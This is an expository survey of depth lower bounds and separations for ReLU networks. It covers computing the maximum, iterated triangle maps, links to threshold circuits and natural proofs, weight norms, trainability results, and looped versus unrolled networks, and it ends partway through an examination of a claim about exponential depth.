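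The required depth does depend on the form of the weights. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert showed in 2025 that if all weights are finite decimals, computing the maximum of n numbers takes at least log₃ n hidden layers, rounded up. As Rueß and colleagues point out, two hidden layers are then too few for ten or more numbers, although they are enough if fractions such as 1/3 are allowed. The limit also applies to weights stored in a computer, because these are binary fractions and therefore finite decimals. The required depth still grows only logarithmically with n, between log₃ n and log₂ n.

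### How wide a two-layer maximum has to be

The open question is now how wide the network must be. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit construction for the maximum of N numbers, with order N² units in the first hidden layer and 2^(O(N log N)) in the second. The table compares its exact widths with those of a tournament that uses three units for each pairwise maximum and two to pass along an unpaired number.

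| Numbers | Tournament: hidden layers | Tournament: width | Zimmermann: first layer | Zimmermann: second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 314 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 9,702 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 22 | 315,872 |
| 10 | 4 | 15 | 56 | about 1.25 trillion |

A general recipe does not give the smallest network in every case. For the maximum of six numbers, *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a network with hidden layers of 17 and 41 units.

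The best lower bounds are far smaller than these widths. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves that a depth-3 network needs a width of at least about d²/8 to compute the maximum of d numbers on the unit cube. At depth k, for k up to log₂ log₂ d, the lower bound is 0.1 × d^(1 + 1/(2^(k−2) − 1)). For 65,536 numbers, these bounds require a width of about 537 million at depth 3 and 264,000 at depth 4, while the tournament has a width of 98,304 at depth 17.

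The argument again collapses the first layer. For each pair of inputs, the maximum has a crease where the two tie for largest. The proof uses a graph whose vertices are the inputs and whose edges join the pairs whose crease is missing from the first layer. If the layer is narrow, the graph has so many edges that it must contain three inputs all joined to each other. Setting the other inputs to very negative values fixes every first-layer unit as on or off, and a depth-2 network would then compute the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible. At greater depths, Safran uses larger groups of mutually joined inputs and removes one layer at a time.

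At depth 3, a network of width order d² can approximate the maximum of d inputs to any desired average squared error, provided its weights may grow as the error shrinks. *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2023) shows that if the weights are at most exponential in d, a width of d²/5 is not enough, even for an error that shrinks polynomially with d. For exact computation, the width of Zimmermann's first layer is within a constant factor of the quadratic lower bound. Nobody has proved that the second layer must grow with the number of inputs, but the only known constructions that work for any number of inputs make it exponentially wide.

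## Real numbers, digits and threshold circuits

Telgarsky's triangle map uses up one binary digit of its input at every application, and the copying map in Safran's hierarchy uses up thousands. In both theorems, the network receives a coordinate as a single real number with as many digits as the proof needs. A Boolean circuit instead receives each binary digit as a separate input, which allows a circuit whose depth does not depend on k to apply the triangle map k times.

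### The triangle map on binary digits

The binary expansion x = 0.b₁b₂b₃... means that x = b₁/2 + b₂/4 + b₃/8 + .... If b₁ = 0, the triangle map f doubles x, which moves every digit one place to the left, so f(x) = 0.b₂b₃b₄.... If b₁ = 1, then f(x) = 2 − 2x. Doubling x gives 1.b₂b₃b₄..., so f(x) = 1 − 0.b₂b₃b₄.... In binary, 1 equals 0.111..., so this subtraction turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0.

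In both cases, digit j of f(x) is b_(j+1) XOR b₁, where XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal.

After a second application, digit j is (b_(j+2) XOR b₁) XOR (b₂ XOR b₁). The two copies of b₁ cancel, which leaves b_(j+2) XOR b₂. The same cancellation happens at every later step, so digit j of f^k(x) is

b_(k+j) XOR b_k

As an example, take the eight-digit number x = 0.10110010, which is 178/256. Applying the triangle map again and again gives, in units of 1/256,

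178 → 156 → 200 → 112 → 224 → 64 → 128 → 256 → 0

The formula gives the fifth iterate directly. Since b₅ = 0, the last three digits, 010, move to the front unchanged, and 0.010 is 1/4, or 64/256. For the third iterate, b₃ = 1, so the last five digits, 10010, flip to 01101. The zeros after the eighth digit also flip to ones, giving 0.01101111..., which equals 0.01110, or 112/256.

The XOR of two bits a and b is "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", which takes two levels of gates. A circuit can therefore compute every digit of f^k(x) in two levels for any k. To write 01110 instead of the equal expansion that ends in endless ones, the circuit should flip a digit only if b_k = 1 and some input digit after it is also 1. This adds a few gates per digit, and the depth stays constant.

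The iteration also becomes trivial on inputs with finitely many digits, because an n-digit number reaches 0 or 1 after n applications and is 0 after every later one.

### What the depth in Telgarsky's theorem is for

In Telgarsky's 2015 classification task, the point i/2^k has label 1 exactly when i is odd, so the label is the point's last binary digit, b_k. A circuit that receives the digits as inputs can output the k-th one without any computation.

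A network that receives x as a real number must turn a difference of 2^(−k) between neighbouring points into a difference of 1 between their labels. By the piece-counting bound, each layer of width m lets the network resolve at most about log₂(2m) more binary digits of x, or about ten for a layer of 512 units. The network in the theorem needs its depth to extract one distant digit of x.

The deep triangle network extracts all the digits along the way. The leading digits of x, f(x), f²(x), … are b₁, b₁ XOR b₂, b₂ XOR b₃, …, so the XOR of the first j of them is b_j. In the example, these leading digits are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (Vardi, Reichman and colleagues, 2021) uses Telgarsky's construction to convert real inputs into polynomially many bits with a network of polynomial size.

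### A function of bits that needs depth for exact output

Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, looked for a function of bits that still needs a deep network, and found one whose output is a real number. Each of the n input bits selects which of its two constants multiplies a running product. In their main example, the factor for bit i is 1 if the bit is 0 and √p_i if the bit is 1, where p_i is the i-th prime. For the bits 1, 0, 1, the product is √2 × 1 × √5 = √10.

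One layer of two ReLUs carries out each step. If a is the product so far, x the next bit, and θ(0) and θ(1) its two constants, the new product is

ReLU(aθ(0) − Mx) + ReLU(aθ(1) − M(1 − x))

where M is at least as large as any product that can occur. If x = 0, the term −M switches the second unit off and the first passes on aθ(0). If x = 1, the first unit is off and the second passes on aθ(1). For the bits 1, 0, 1, the running product goes from 1 to 1.414, stays at 1.414, and ends at 3.162.

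The network has n hidden layers of two units each, so its depth is n + 1. The width of two assumes that layer i can read bit i directly. If signals pass only from one layer to the next, the early layers must also carry the bits that later layers need, which raises the width to at most n + 1.

Krishnan and Mossel proved that if a ReLU network of depth D and width w computes this product exactly on all 2^n inputs, then w^D is at least of order 2^n. The proof assumes that w is at least n and allows any real weights.

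The proof counts paths through the network. For a fixed input, each ReLU is either on and outputs its weighted sum, or off and outputs 0. The network's output is then a sum over all paths from an input or a unit's constant to the output unit. If every ReLU on a path is on, the path contributes its starting value times the product of its weights. Otherwise it contributes 0. If the inputs are bits, each path therefore contributes either 0 or a number fixed by the weights and constants.

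The two-unit triangle network, 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), has three paths, with products 2, −4 and (−1/2) × (−4) = 2. At x = 1 both units are on, and the output is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0. At x = 0 both units are off, so the sum is empty and the output is 0.

So every output of a network on bits is the sum of some of the numbers in a fixed list, which has one number per path. At most n × w^(D−1) paths start at the inputs and fewer than w^D start at the constants, so the list has fewer than 2w^D numbers when w is at least n.

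The 2^n possible products cannot all be sums of numbers from a short list. For n = 3 the products are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30. Besicovitch proved in 1940 that no product of this kind is a sum of rational multiples of the others. A list of N numbers has at most N such sums that are independent in this sense, so 2w^D must exceed 2^n.

With 1,000 bits and width 1,000, the depth must be at least 101. This bound is nearly tight, because a layer can process several bits at once. To process s bits, a layer has one unit for each of the 2^s patterns. Each unit computes a times its pattern's factor and subtracts M for every bit that disagrees with the pattern, so only the unit with the correct pattern stays on. For n = 1,000 and s = 10, this gives a network of depth 101 and width 2,014, including the units that carry unread bits. At that width, the lower bound on depth is 92.

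The required depth thus grows like n/log n at polynomial width, and never faster than n. The same trade-off holds for the triangle map.

The lower bound depends on the function's constants being irrational and changing from step to step. If every step used the same two constants, the product would depend only on how many bits are 1, and one hidden layer of n units would compute it. Because the rule changes at every step, a recurrent network that reuses its weights does not compute the function in the same way. If all weights are rational, every number on the list is rational, and no network of any size can output √2 exactly. The theorem therefore has no counterpart for networks whose weights a computer stores as finite strings of digits.

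### The same product to a finite number of digits

A threshold gate takes bits as inputs and outputs 1 if a weighted sum of them passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. TC0 is the class of functions that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of these gates can compute. These circuits can add a long list of numbers in depth 2 and multiply two numbers in depth 3.

Krishnan and Mossel point out that TC0 circuits of size polynomial in n and N also compute the first N binary digits of the running product. The circuit works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For each bit, it selects one of two stored numbers, ln θ(0) or ln θ(1). It adds the n selected numbers and evaluates the exponential of the sum with the first terms of its power series. For the bits 1, 0, 1, it adds 0.3466, 0 and 0.8047 to get 1.1513, whose exponential is 3.162. Each stage takes constant depth.

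A constant-depth ReLU network of polynomial width can do the same, because two ReLUs can imitate a threshold gate. If the gate's weights and threshold are integers and z is the weighted sum minus the threshold, then ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 when z ≤ −1. Constant depth is therefore enough to get any polynomial number of digits in n correct, and the lower bound on depth applies only to exact output.

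### Lower bounds for networks are lower bounds for circuits

Pairs of ReLUs can imitate threshold gates, which makes it hard to find a function of bits with a yes-or-no answer that provably needs deep ReLU networks. Krishnan and Mossel state this obstacle as a theorem. If networks of polynomial width, with weights of polynomially many digits, cannot compute an explicit function at any constant depth, then the function is not in TC0. This is because replacing each gate of a small, constant-depth threshold circuit with ReLUs would give a small, constant-depth ReLU network. Proving a depth lower bound for such networks is therefore at least as hard as proving a lower bound for threshold circuits.

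Lower bounds for threshold circuits are scarce. At depth 2, exponential bounds are known when the weights are polynomially bounded. With arbitrary weights, Kane and Williams proved in 2016 that an explicit function needs about n^(5/2) wires (connections between gates). *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, August 2026) raised this to nearly n³, but for a more complicated function, which may take exponential time and an NP oracle to compute.

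For larger depths d, *Depth-d Threshold Circuits vs. Depth-(d+1) AND-OR Trees* (Hatami, Hoza and colleagues, 2022) gives the best lower bounds then known as n^(1+γ) wires, where γ shrinks exponentially with d. If γ were exactly 2^(−d), the bound at depth 10 for a million input bits would exceed a million wires by 1.4%.

AI systems proved several long-sought lower bounds in autumn 2026, so any statement about what is still open needs a date. Some of these bounds are for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which are weaker than threshold circuits. OpenAI improved on Håstad's 40-year-old bounds at depth 3, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) proves even stronger ones.

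OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication also contains a superlinear lower bound for testing whether a list has a repeated entry. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to carry the bound over to circuits of two-input gates. These circuits can simulate threshold gates with small integer weights using few gates per wire, so a strong enough bound would beat the 2022 record for deep circuits of such threshold gates. Nobody has yet calculated an explicit exponent for the bound.

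None of these results proves a superpolynomial lower bound on the size of constant-depth threshold circuits, which is needed to show that a function lies outside TC0.

### From real inputs to threshold circuits

The theorem on yes-or-no answers does not apply directly to networks with real inputs, and Telgarsky's theorem shows that real inputs can make a difference. But if the target function changes slowly, most of the inputs' digits don't matter. Suppose a function of 100 inputs between 0 and 1 has slope at most 100, and the permitted error is 0.01. Rounding every input to 16 binary digits changes the function's value by less than 0.008 and leaves 1,600 bits of input. One hidden layer of polynomial width can extract those bits, except for inputs very close to a rounding boundary.

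Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, turned this idea into a theorem about depth separations. It places three conditions on the target and the distribution of the d inputs, where "polynomially small" means at most one divided by a polynomial in d:

- **Almost-bounded support.** For every polynomially small δ, all inputs except a share δ lie in a cube [−R, R]^d with R polynomial in d.
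- **Almost-bounded conditional density.** Given the other coordinates, the probability density of each coordinate stays below a polynomial in d, except with polynomially small probability. This excludes continuous distributions that concentrate on extremely small regions.
- **Approximately bounded target.** Capping the target's values at some polynomial in d changes it by only a polynomially small average squared error.

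Let k and k′ be constant depths with k′ > k ≥ 4. Suppose that polynomial-width ReLU networks of depth k′ can approximate the target to within any polynomially small error, but those of depth k cannot. Then there is a function that polynomial-size threshold circuits can compute at depth 3k′ + 1 but not at depth k − 2. For example, separating ReLU depth 5 from depth 4 would separate threshold depth 16 from depth 2.

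Vardi and Shamir convert the deep ReLU network into a threshold circuit. They first cap the network's output at a polynomial bound B and round the inputs to a grid of polynomial fineness. Rounding might change the output a lot, because the network may be extremely steep. To show that this rarely happens, they vary one coordinate at a time. Along a single coordinate, a network of constant depth and polynomial width has only polynomially many linear pieces. Since the output stays between −B and B, a piece with slope s can be at most 2B/s long. If B = 1 and there are 1,000 pieces, those with a slope above a million have a total length of at most 0.002. The condition on density ensures that inputs seldom fall on these steep pieces.

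The next step is to replace the network's weights with fractions that need only polynomially many digits, which hardly changes the output on the grid. Threshold gates can then carry out the remaining multiplications and additions on digits. In the resulting network, the first layer converts the inputs to bits, the next 3k′ + 1 layers form a threshold circuit, and the last layer converts bits back to a number.

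Suppose a threshold circuit of polynomial size and depth k − 2 computed the same function of bits. Adding the two conversion layers would turn it into a ReLU network of depth k that approximates the target, which contradicts the assumption.

The two conversion layers also explain why the theorem starts at k = 4. For k = 3, the reduction would leave threshold circuits of depth 1, which are single gates. A single gate cannot compute even the XOR of two bits, so separating larger depths from depth 1 is easy and the reduction would add nothing new. For k = 4, it would settle whether some larger constant depth beats depth 2 with arbitrary weights, and for k = 5 it would do the same for depth 3. Safran listed both problems as open in August 2026.

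Vardi and colleagues extended the obstacle to separations where the deeper network's depth grows with d. They consider targets on the cube [0, 1]^d whose slope is at most polynomial and whose values can be computed in exponential time. If polynomial-size networks of some constant depth k ≥ 4 cannot approximate such a target, then some problem solvable in exponential time has no polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth k − 2. As of 2021, no one had proved this even for circuits of depth 2.

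Both requirements on the target are necessary. Without the limit on slope, the triangle map is a counterexample, because applying it k times gives slope 2^k. Without the requirement of an algorithm, a counting argument shows that some functions of slope 1 have no polynomial-size network with weights of polynomially many digits, at any depth, because there are more essentially different functions of slope 1 than there are such networks. The argument does not identify any of these functions.

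### Natural proofs

For larger depths, the method of proof faces a further obstacle, which Razborov and Rudich described in 1997. A typical proof of a circuit lower bound finds a property that the hard function has and that no function with small circuits has. They call such a proof natural if a noticeable share of all functions also have the property, and a computer can check for it in time polynomial in the length of the truth table, the list of the function's outputs on all 2^n inputs.

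A pseudorandom function has a small circuit with a secret key built in, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a function whose outputs are coin tosses. The property used in a natural proof would be such a test, because random functions have it fairly often and functions with small circuits never do. So if a class of circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, no natural proof can give a superpolynomial lower bound against that class.

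Naor and Reingold, and separately Krause and Lucks, constructed candidate pseudorandom functions that polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute. The obstacle therefore applies to threshold circuits of depth 4 or more. By Vardi and Shamir's reduction, it also applies to separations from ReLU depth 6 or more that meet their three conditions.

The obstacle applies only to natural proofs, so it does not make such bounds impossible. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the permanent, a polynomial in the entries of a matrix, has no polynomial-size circuits of addition and multiplication gates. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that both proofs end with diagonalization, which constructs a function that differs from every small circuit on some input. He says this should let them avoid the natural-proofs obstacle.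 The proofs concern circuits that compute with numbers and polynomials, so they do not settle the questions about threshold circuits.

The obstacle also depends on the candidates being secure. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) expects new algorithms to break some cryptographic systems now in use. An algorithm that broke both depth-4 candidates would remove the current reason to think natural proofs must fail at that depth.

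Krishnan and Mossel's path-counting argument is not a natural proof, because it uses a property of real-valued outputs rather than of a truth table. They suggest looking for other such arithmetic properties that still hold when the output has only polynomially many digits. By their theorem on yes-or-no answers, success would give a new lower bound for threshold circuits.

### How the known separations avoid the obstacle

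The known theorems on depth are compatible with all this because each one falls outside the reduction in a specific way.

| Theorem | Depths compared | What keeps it outside the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | 3 and 2 | The smaller depth is below 4 |
| Telgarsky | Growing and constant | The larger depth is not constant, and the slope is exponential |
| Safran, average error | k + 1 and k, for every k ≥ 2 | For k ≥ 4, all inputs lie exponentially far from the origin |
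| Safran, exact | 4 and 3 | The smaller depth is below 4, and the network must match the target everywhere |
| Krishnan and Mossel | n + 1 and far below n/log n | The larger depth is not constant, and the output must be exact |

Eldan and Shamir's theorem meets all three conditions. Their distribution is heavy-tailed, but all except a polynomially small share of it lies within a polynomial distance of the origin.

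Safran's hierarchy violates the condition on support. Shrinking the inputs to fit the unit ball fixes this but concentrates them on cubes of exponentially small side length, which violates the condition on density. A version with polynomial radius and constant slope would satisfy all three conditions, and for k ≥ 4 it would imply new lower bounds for threshold circuits.

The reduction does not cover separations from depth 3, so results of this kind do not explain why those separations were so hard to find. Vardi and Shamir identified a different difficulty. Until 2020, every separation with continuous inputs used a target that was a radial function, reducible to one, or a function of a single coordinate. For well-behaved distributions, if networks of a larger constant depth can approximate such a target, depth-3 networks of polynomial width can too. Separating depth 4 from depth 3 therefore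 required a new kind of target, and Safran's copying map is one.

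## Weight size and training

Most of the separations above do not account for the size of the weights, and none of them shows that training would find the small deep network. Both omissions limit what the separations imply about networks used in practice.

### Steepness and the number of examples

The k-fold triangle map has slopes of ±2^k, so after ten applications, a change of 0.001 in the input can move the output from 0 to 1. In 2015 Telgarsky pointed out that this steepness matters for the statistical question of how many training examples a network needs before it performs as well on new data as on the training data.

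Some statistical bounds depend on the numbers of units and layers. Such a bound grows like k² for the deep triangle network but is exponential for a shallow network with exponentially many units, so depth appears to reduce the number of examples needed. Other bounds depend on the Lipschitz constant of the function, which is 2^k whichever network computes it, and an analysis based on this constant can remove the apparent benefit of depth.

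No weight in the deep network is larger than 4. The function is steep because each copy of the triangle map doubles the slope.

### A norm that counts amplification

In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) measure the size of a function in a way that accounts for this compounding. For one input between −1 and 1, they start with the straight lines wx + b where w and b lie between −1 and 1. Class 2 contains the weighted sums of ReLUs of these lines in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Class 3 is built the same way from class-2 functions, and so on. The sums can have any number of terms, and the classes include limits of these sums, so they don't restrict width. The depth-L norm of a function is the smallest factor by which class L can be scaled and still contain the function.

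Any ReLU network gives an upper bound on the norm. To compute it, one multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output, then adds the products. Moving a factor from one layer to the next does not change this total.

Nakhleh and Nowak proved that, with one input, extra depth can at most halve the norm. Their proof tracks the total change of slope, which is 4 for a triangle whose slope goes from 2 to −2. Suppose a function falls below zero with slope −s, then turns and rises above zero with slope t. The turn changes the slope by s + t. ReLU flattens the negative stretch and leaves two kinks, of sizes s and t, so the total stays the same. The total can grow only if the function is negative at an end of the interval, because ReLU then adds a kink without removing a turn. Nakhleh and Nowak add a term for each end that is large enough to offset this kink. The new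 total is at most 2 for the initial straight lines, and neither ReLUs nor the permitted sums can increase it. Therefore, a function in any class, however deep, has a total change of slope of at most 2.

The k-fold triangle map has 2^k − 1 kinks between 0 and 1, and each changes the slope by 2^(k+1). Fitting the function into any class requires scaling it down by a factor of at least (2^k − 1) × 2^k, which is more than a million for k = 10. This factor is the function's minimum norm at every depth.

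Scaling the triangle map down to fit class 2 removes the oscillations that iterating it produces, just as lowering its peak to 1/2 does. One sixth of the triangle map belongs to class 2, but applying it ten times gives a single triangle with 1/118,098 of the original's height.

Different measures of network complexity can lead to opposite conclusions about the same function. The table compares two networks that compute the triangle map applied ten times.

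| Measure | Ten hidden layers of 2 units | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 20 | 1,024 |
| Sum over paths | about 64 million | about 2.1 million |
| Sum of squared weights | about 385 | at least 4.19 million |

The deep network has a larger sum over paths than the shallow one, because each of its copies multiplies that sum by at least 2 + 4 = 6 but the total change of slope by only about 4. Its sum of squared weights, however, is about 10,000 times smaller. Doubling every weight in a network with ten layers of weights and no constants multiplies its output by 1,024 but its sum of squares by only 4, so the sum of squares barely reflects amplification across layers.

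Weight decay, a standard training penalty, keeps the sum of squared weights small. Parkinson and co-authors showed in 2024 that some depth separations survive under it. If a target function requires exponential width at depth 2 but only polynomial width at depth 3, the sum of squared weights it requires is also exponential at depth 2 and polynomial at depth 3. So although Nakhleh and Nowak's result shows that the advantage of depth on oscillating functions comes from amplification, it does not show that networks trained with weight decay lack that advantage.

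With several inputs, the limit on the total change of slope applies along every line through the centre of the unit ball, so a target that oscillates fast along any one of these lines has a large norm at every depth. Some functions still need depth 3 to have a finite norm. For example, the pyramid max(0, a − |x₁| − ... − |x_d|) has a finite norm at depth 3 but an infinite one at depth 2 when there are two or more inputs. Nobody knows whether depth 4 gives any more functions a finite norm.

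### A network that exists but that training misses

In 2016 Telgarsky hoped that a better description of the functions that need depth might lead to algorithms for finding their structure. The alternating labels from the 2015 theorem show why that structure is hard to find with gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

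Suppose the error is half the average squared gap between output and label. The gradient for a weight is then the average of (output − label) × h(x), where h(x) is the rate at which the output at x changes with that weight. Each label is 1/2 plus or minus 1/2, with alternating signs, so the contributions of neighbouring points nearly cancel. With 2^k points, the alternating part contributes at most V/2^(k+1) to the gradient in absolute value, where V is the total amount by which h rises and falls over the interval. For k = 40 and V = 1, this is less than 10^(−12). If a network oscillates little at the start of training, its gradient is therefore almost the same as if every label were 1/2, and it gives almost no information about the deep network that fits every label.

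In 2019 Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz studied gradient-based training on data with a fractal structure, in which a pattern repeats at finer and finer scales. Deep networks can represent such data efficiently, but shallow ones cannot. They proved that training is likely to fail, even for a deep network, when the data concentrate on the finest details. They also conjectured that whether a deep network can be trained successfully generally depends on whether a shallower network can approximate the target well.

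Itay Safran and Jason Lee then gave the first proof that training can benefit from an extra layer. In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, the target is again the indicator of a ball. Gradient descent learns it efficiently with two layers of sigmoid units (smooth steps from 0 to 1), keeping the first layer's random weights fixed. As in Safran and Shamir's theorem on balls, the lower bound for networks with one layer of nonlinear units applies only to squared errors below order 1/d⁴. A shallow network might therefore still approximate the target closely, so the result does not refute the conjecture.

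### Learning products layer by layer

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved a separation of this type for deeper networks. Their inputs are d random signs, each +1 or −1, where d is a power of two. For d = 8, one of their targets is

(1/√3) × [ (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈)/2 + (x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈)/√2 + x₁x₂···x₈ ]

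Each product in a later group is the product of two products from the previous group. The factors make each group contribute equally to the target's average square, which is 1.

Their learner has log₂ d + 1 layers, or 11 for d = 1,024. Each layer receives the original signs and the products that the previous layer kept, and forms all products of at most two of these. Training proceeds one layer at a time, with fresh examples for each:

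1. Set all of the layer's weights to 0.
2. Take the candidate products one by one, and use gradient steps to choose the weight that best reduces the squared error.
3. Reset the weight to 0 if it is below a threshold, and pass the products with nonzero weights to the next layer.

If a product appears twice, the first copy has already fitted that part of the target, so the second copy's weight stays close to 0 and is reset. With d = 1,024, each layer tests about 2.1 million candidates, compared with the 2^1,024 possible products of 1,024 signs.

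The procedure works because it can use the short products to find the long ones. If the target were only the product of all the signs, no product of two signs would correlate with it, and the procedure would keep nothing. This matches Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's finding that training needs coarse structure to start from.

The numbers of units, examples and steps are all polynomial in d, but the polynomial is large. For d = 1,024 and an error of 0.1, the theorem requires about 10^36 examples per layer, ignoring a constant factor. Ren and colleagues leave open whether ordinary gradient descent on all layers at once would succeed.

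The lower bound applies to networks of constant depth and polynomial width with smooth units, such as tanh or GELU, and a limit on how far each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Replacing each unit with a polynomial shows that the whole network is close to a polynomial of degree far below √d. Products of different sets of random signs are uncorrelated, so such a polynomial is uncorrelated with every product of √d or more signs. These products account for at least a third of the target's average square. For large d, the network's root-mean-square error is therefore at least 1/4, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs 0.

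The theorem fails without its limit on the weights. The product of m signs is a parity, so one hidden layer of about m ReLUs can compute it. A depth-2 ReLU network with about d log₂ d hidden units, or about 10,000 for d = 1,024, therefore computes the target exactly. But its first layer stretches some vectors by a factor of at least d, whereas the theorem permits only a tiny power of d. For two hidden layers, the exponent must be below 1/4,096, so a layer may double the length of a vector only if d exceeds 2^4,096. The theorem thus separates deep networks from shallow ones with small weights, but implies little about shallow networks with weights of ordinary size.

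### Trained recurrent and feedforward networks of equal depth

Experiments can test directly whether sharing weights between layers helps or hurts. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021), an early example, compares feedforward networks with recurrent ones that have the same number of layers after unrolling. The recurrent networks repeat one block between the first and last layers, while the feedforward networks use separate weights for each repetition of the block. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a recurrent network with 12 million weights and an unrolled depth of 15 was almost exactly as accurate as a 15-layer feedforward network with 31 million.

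A second task was to mark the shortest path through a maze, and a solution counted as correct only if every pixel was right. The table gives the accuracy on small mazes for networks whose filters cover a wide area.

| Layers after unrolling | Recurrent | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.07% | 75.59% |
| 12 | 90.41% | 90.58% |
| 16 | 94.70% | 93.84% |
| 20 | 95.19% | 95.00% |

Finding a path is the most similar of these tasks to an iterated computation, and the feedforward networks did as well without extra layers. This is evidence against an exponential increase in depth, though only for short computations.

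More recent experiments use looped transformers, language models that apply the same block of layers several times. *Looped Transformers* (2026) defines their effective recurrent depth as the number of layers in the block times the number of repetitions. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis kept the total at 20 layers, counting each repetition, with two at each end and 16 in the middle. The middle was either 16 separate layers or a block of 8, 4 or 2 layers repeated 2, 4 or 8 times, respectively, so all four designs did nearly the same amount of computation per word. They trained 116 models on educational web text with six computing budgets.

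The models with separate layers predicted held-out text better at every budget, and the gap widened with the number of repetitions. With eight repetitions, the looped model assigned a typical next word a probability about 10% lower than the model with separate layers did. From all the runs, Schwethelm and colleagues estimated that a block repeated r times is equivalent to about r^0.46 separate blocks. Four repetitions are equivalent to about 1.9 blocks, although they take as much computation as four. A looped model with 410 million weights matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but training it took as much computation as training an ordinary one with a billion.

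The exponent rose to 0.65 when the model carried two parallel streams of information between repetitions, and fell to 0.38 when training sent gradients through only the later repetitions.

Any looped model can be unrolled into one with separate layers, so the experiment measures how much a trained model gains when those layers can have different weights. Text prediction improves considerably, perhaps because separate layers can store more facts. The evidence on reasoning is mixed. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites 2025 work by Saunshi and co-authors in which a k-layer transformer looped L times nearly matched one with kL separate layers on reasoning-heavy tasks. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems, and consider the question unresolved at the budgets available to them.

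## Unrolling: how many layers an iterated computation needs

Unrolling any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps gives a feedforward network with one block per step. The number of layers an iterated computation needs therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. This contradicts Fein-Ashley's claim of exponential growth, although the theorems cited for that claim are correct.

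### One block per step

Suppose a ReLU network F of depth D and width w computes one step of a rule. It takes the current state s, a list of numbers, and outputs the next state F(s). If we connect T copies of F in sequence, with the outputs of each copy as the inputs of the next, the last copy outputs exactly the state T steps after s.

Each copy has D − 1 hidden layers, and the affine maps at every join merge, as they did for the triangle map. The whole network has T(D − 1) hidden layers, so its depth is T(D − 1) + 1, which is at most T·D, and its width is still w. If one step takes depth 3, a hundred steps take depth 201. The construction works for any network that computes F, and its output is exact at every input.

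Many rules also use a fixed list of data y at every step, so the feedforward network has to carry y to every block. This takes two extra units per layer for each entry yᵢ, since ReLU(yᵢ) − ReLU(−yᵢ) = yᵢ. If each step reads a new input, the early layers also have to carry the inputs that later blocks will read.

The recurrent network in Telgarsky's 2015 paper, for example, has only three distinct nodes: ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1/2), and the outer ReLU that combines them. Unrolling it for k iterations gives the 2k-layer deep network in the paper's theorem.

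Telgarsky also compared how many parameters different models need for this task as k grows. The recurrent network needs a constant number, and the deep feedforward network needs a number proportional to k. A weighted sum of decision stumps, which are classifiers with a single threshold, needs a number exponential in k.

### What unrolling multiplies

Consider a recurrent network whose state is 1,000 numbers. At each step it multiplies the state by a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, adds a separate constant to each number and applies ReLU. The table shows what 100 steps require, excluding the maps that read the input and write the output.

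| Resource | Recurrent network | Unrolled network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Connections | 1 million | 100 million |
| Distinct weights and constants | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Multiplications per input | 100 million | 100 million |
| Layers computed one after another | 100 | 100 |

Unrolling multiplies the number of units and connections by T. The number of distinct weights stays the same if the copies share them, and the amount of arithmetic does not increase.

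The last row is the most relevant to the claim about depth. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, define computational depth as the longest chain of connections and nonlinear operations between input and output. By that definition, the recurrent network is as deep as its unrolled copy. It needs less hardware because it reuses the same connections in every cycle, but it needs just as many sequential steps.

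A feedforward network can also give each block its own weights, and *Random Recursive Models* (2026) notes that this is the usual arrangement. For a given number of layers, feedforward networks therefore include every unrolled recurrent network. The reverse does not hold, because, as van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out, a deep feedforward network compresses into a recurrent one only if it can usefully repeat the same operation.

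### The claim of exponential depth

Fein-Ashley's Theorem 7.1 concerns a rule G(s, y) that updates a state s with the help of data y. It measures distance with a Bregman divergence, a generalisation of squared distance. The rule must contract: one application multiplies the divergence between any two states by at most a factor γ below 1. The iterative network averages the old state with the new one,

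s_(t+1) = (1 − α_t) s_t + α_t G(s_t, y), with α_t = 2/(t + 2)

and Fein-Ashley claims that its divergence from the fixed point is at most C/(t + 1)² after t steps. If C = 1, the divergence falls to ε = 0.0001 after about 100 steps.

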